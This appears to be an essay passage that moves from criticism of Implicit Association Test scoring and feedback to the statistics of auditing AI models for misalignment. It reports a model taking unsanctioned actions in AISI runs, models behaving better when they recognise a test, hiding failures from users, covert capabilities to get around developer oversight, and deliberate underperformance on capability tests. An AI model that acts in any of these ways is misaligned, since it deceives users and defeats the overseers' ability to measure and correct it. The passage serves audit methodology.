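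*Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, a reanalysis of two influential IAT studies, shows why the zero point matters. In one of them, people's behavior was consistent with a bias in favor of Black people, although the original study had suggested the opposite. The researchers also could not predict individuals' behavior from their scores.

### Telling people about their hidden preferences

By 2006, people had taken IATs on the original public website more than a million times. Blanton and Jaccard report that the site told 73% of those who took the race test that they had some preference for White people, and told 43% that it was strong. They objected that no research had linked these labels to anything people did. The site briefly disclaimed the validity of its interpretations, but Blanton and Jaccard thought its detailed feedback and the researchers' impressive credentials would outweigh the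 disclaimer.

The argument continued in an exchange with Greenwald, Nosek and Sriram, who disclosed that they partly owned intellectual property related to the test. In their rejoinder, *Arbitrary Metrics Redux*, Blanton and Jaccard (2006) argued that making a scale less arbitrary is a different task from showing that it is valid or finding a rational zero. In *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice*, Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues (2015) objected that the usual reading of IAT scores had fueled calls for changes in organizational and legal practice.

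Kate Ratliff and Colin Tucker Smith, who both worked for Project Implicit, explain its position in a chapter that Schimmack quotes and criticizes in Replication Index's *Project Implicit*. They say that the IAT is an effective way to teach people about bias but that nobody should use it for diagnosis or selection. For example, a court could use it to teach jurors about bias but not to choose them. They add that the organization's scientific advisory board often discusses whether giving people feedback is ethical, and has so far decided that it is.

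Ratliff and Smith also explain the cutoffs for calling a preference slight, moderate or strong, which are about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 standard deviations from zero. Since the standard deviation of D is rarely above 0.5, the cutoffs are D scores of about 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65. Ratliff and Smith call these cutoffs somewhat conservative because they are higher than the usual conventions for small, medium and large effects. Schimmack replies that those conventions describe differences between group averages and don't show how uncertain one person's score is.

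He is right about this, and the uncertainty is large. If D has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a retest correlation of .50, a woman's scores will vary from sitting to sitting with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − .50) = 0.35. If her scores average 0.50 over many sittings, the website would call her preference moderate in only about a third of them and strong in another third. In the rest, it would report a slight preference, none, or even the opposite one.

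Schimmack says that an intelligence test correlating .6 with true intelligence would wrongly place 20% of people with above-average intelligence below average, but the formula for correct placements gives about 30%. He also objects to Ratliff and Smith citing people's surprise and resistance as a reason to think the attitude test reveals something new, because an inaccurate test would surprise people too. An auditor would make the same mistake by treating a model's denial as a sign that it is hiding something.

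The rule against diagnosis is sensible but hard to reconcile with the feedback. Telling a woman that she has a strong automatic preference is a diagnosis in the ordinary sense, even if nobody uses it to reject her for a job. The website could still teach people about bias by showing how much a person's score is likely to vary.

Scores for AI models need the same care. The scale for test recognition in the Mythos 5.2 audits does define its points. According to cheema, a score of 1 means no sign of recognition, and scores of 2 to 5, which are still below the cutoff of 6, mean that the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model did. These definitions are much better than a bare number, but even a score of 6 or more doesn't show whether the choice that recognition shaped was serious. An auditor who reports a "deceptiveness" score of 7 should also report what models with that score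 have done, such as how many times in 10,000 tasks they hid a failure from the user.

### One model and thousands of runs

Most validity figures from research on people describe differences between people. If an integrity test correlates .15 with misconduct, employees with high scores misbehave somewhat less, on average, than those with low scores. An auditor who has only one model can't calculate such a correlation, because she has nothing to compare it with. But she can run the model as often as she likes, which a psychologist can't do with a person.

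More runs reduce random error, but if the test conditions are unusual, they don't show how often a model misbehaves under ordinary ones. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%, and with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. If the proportion stayed the same over 4,300 runs, the range would shrink to about 20% to 22%. That range would still apply only to a model with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic notes that AISI gave models internet access as standard in such tests at the time but no longer does.

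More runs can even make the auditor surer of a wrong answer. In an earlier example, a model misbehaved in 10% of runs when it didn't recognize the test, but in only 4.6% of the auditor's runs overall, because it often recognized the test. After 100 runs, her estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. After 10,000, she would put the rate between 4.2% and 5.0% and confidently rule out the true rate of 10%.

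Using too few scenarios has a similar effect. If the model's rate of misconduct varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over 25 scenarios has a standard error of at least 10/√25 = 2 points, however many times she runs each one. She needs 100 scenarios to reduce it to 1 point. With a single model, scenarios play the role of people in a psychological study, so she should spend her effort on finding more scenarios.

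Whether repeating a test helps also depends on why the test makes mistakes. Perhaps any harmless model has a 10% chance of triggering the test on each run, while a model with the motive has an 80% chance. Ten runs would then separate the two quite well, since we'd expect about one positive result from a harmless model and eight from a model with the motive. But perhaps one harmless model in ten has a habit, such as writing evasively, that triggers the test every time. Ten positive results would then be no more informative than one, and the chance that the model has the motive would still be 7.5%. To find out which is true, the auditor has to test other models that she has good reason to think harmless, because running the suspected model again can't tell her.

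### METR's review of Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic had to make a judgment of this kind in August 2026, when it raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, as of July 15. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research.

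Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Anthropic also claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests.

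Two of these reasons serve as a base rate, since they concern how often misalignment arises in other models. Passing the alignment tests lowers the chance further, unless a misaligned model could evade them so well that it was no more likely to be flagged than a harmless one. The evidence from earlier models has the same weakness, because a misaligned model that evaded detection would have been recorded as harmless. Underestimating models' covert capabilities would therefore undermine several of the reasons at once.

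Anthropic acknowledges limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment might appear only in hard-to-find circumstances.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

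Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement does not independently confirm the report's judgment, because they based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If that version omitted something important, both judgments could be wrong for the same reason. They also describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

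In May, METR had reached a similar judgment about a different risk. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic hadn't shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model's abilities.

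In both cases the reviewers could reach a verdict about risk because they didn't have to determine the motive. Suppose they could only put the chance of a dangerous motive between 1% and 20%. If a model with such a motive had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be between one in a million and one in 50,000, which is small either way. If a more capable model had a one in ten chance, the risk would be between one in 1,000 and one in 50, and the uncertainty about its motive would matter a great deal.

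If a verdict depends on a model lacking certain abilities, the auditor has to reassess it whenever a more capable model arrives. She should say which abilities those are and what test result would change her mind. She also has to consider whether the model deliberately did badly on those tests, since a hidden motive might give it a reason to.
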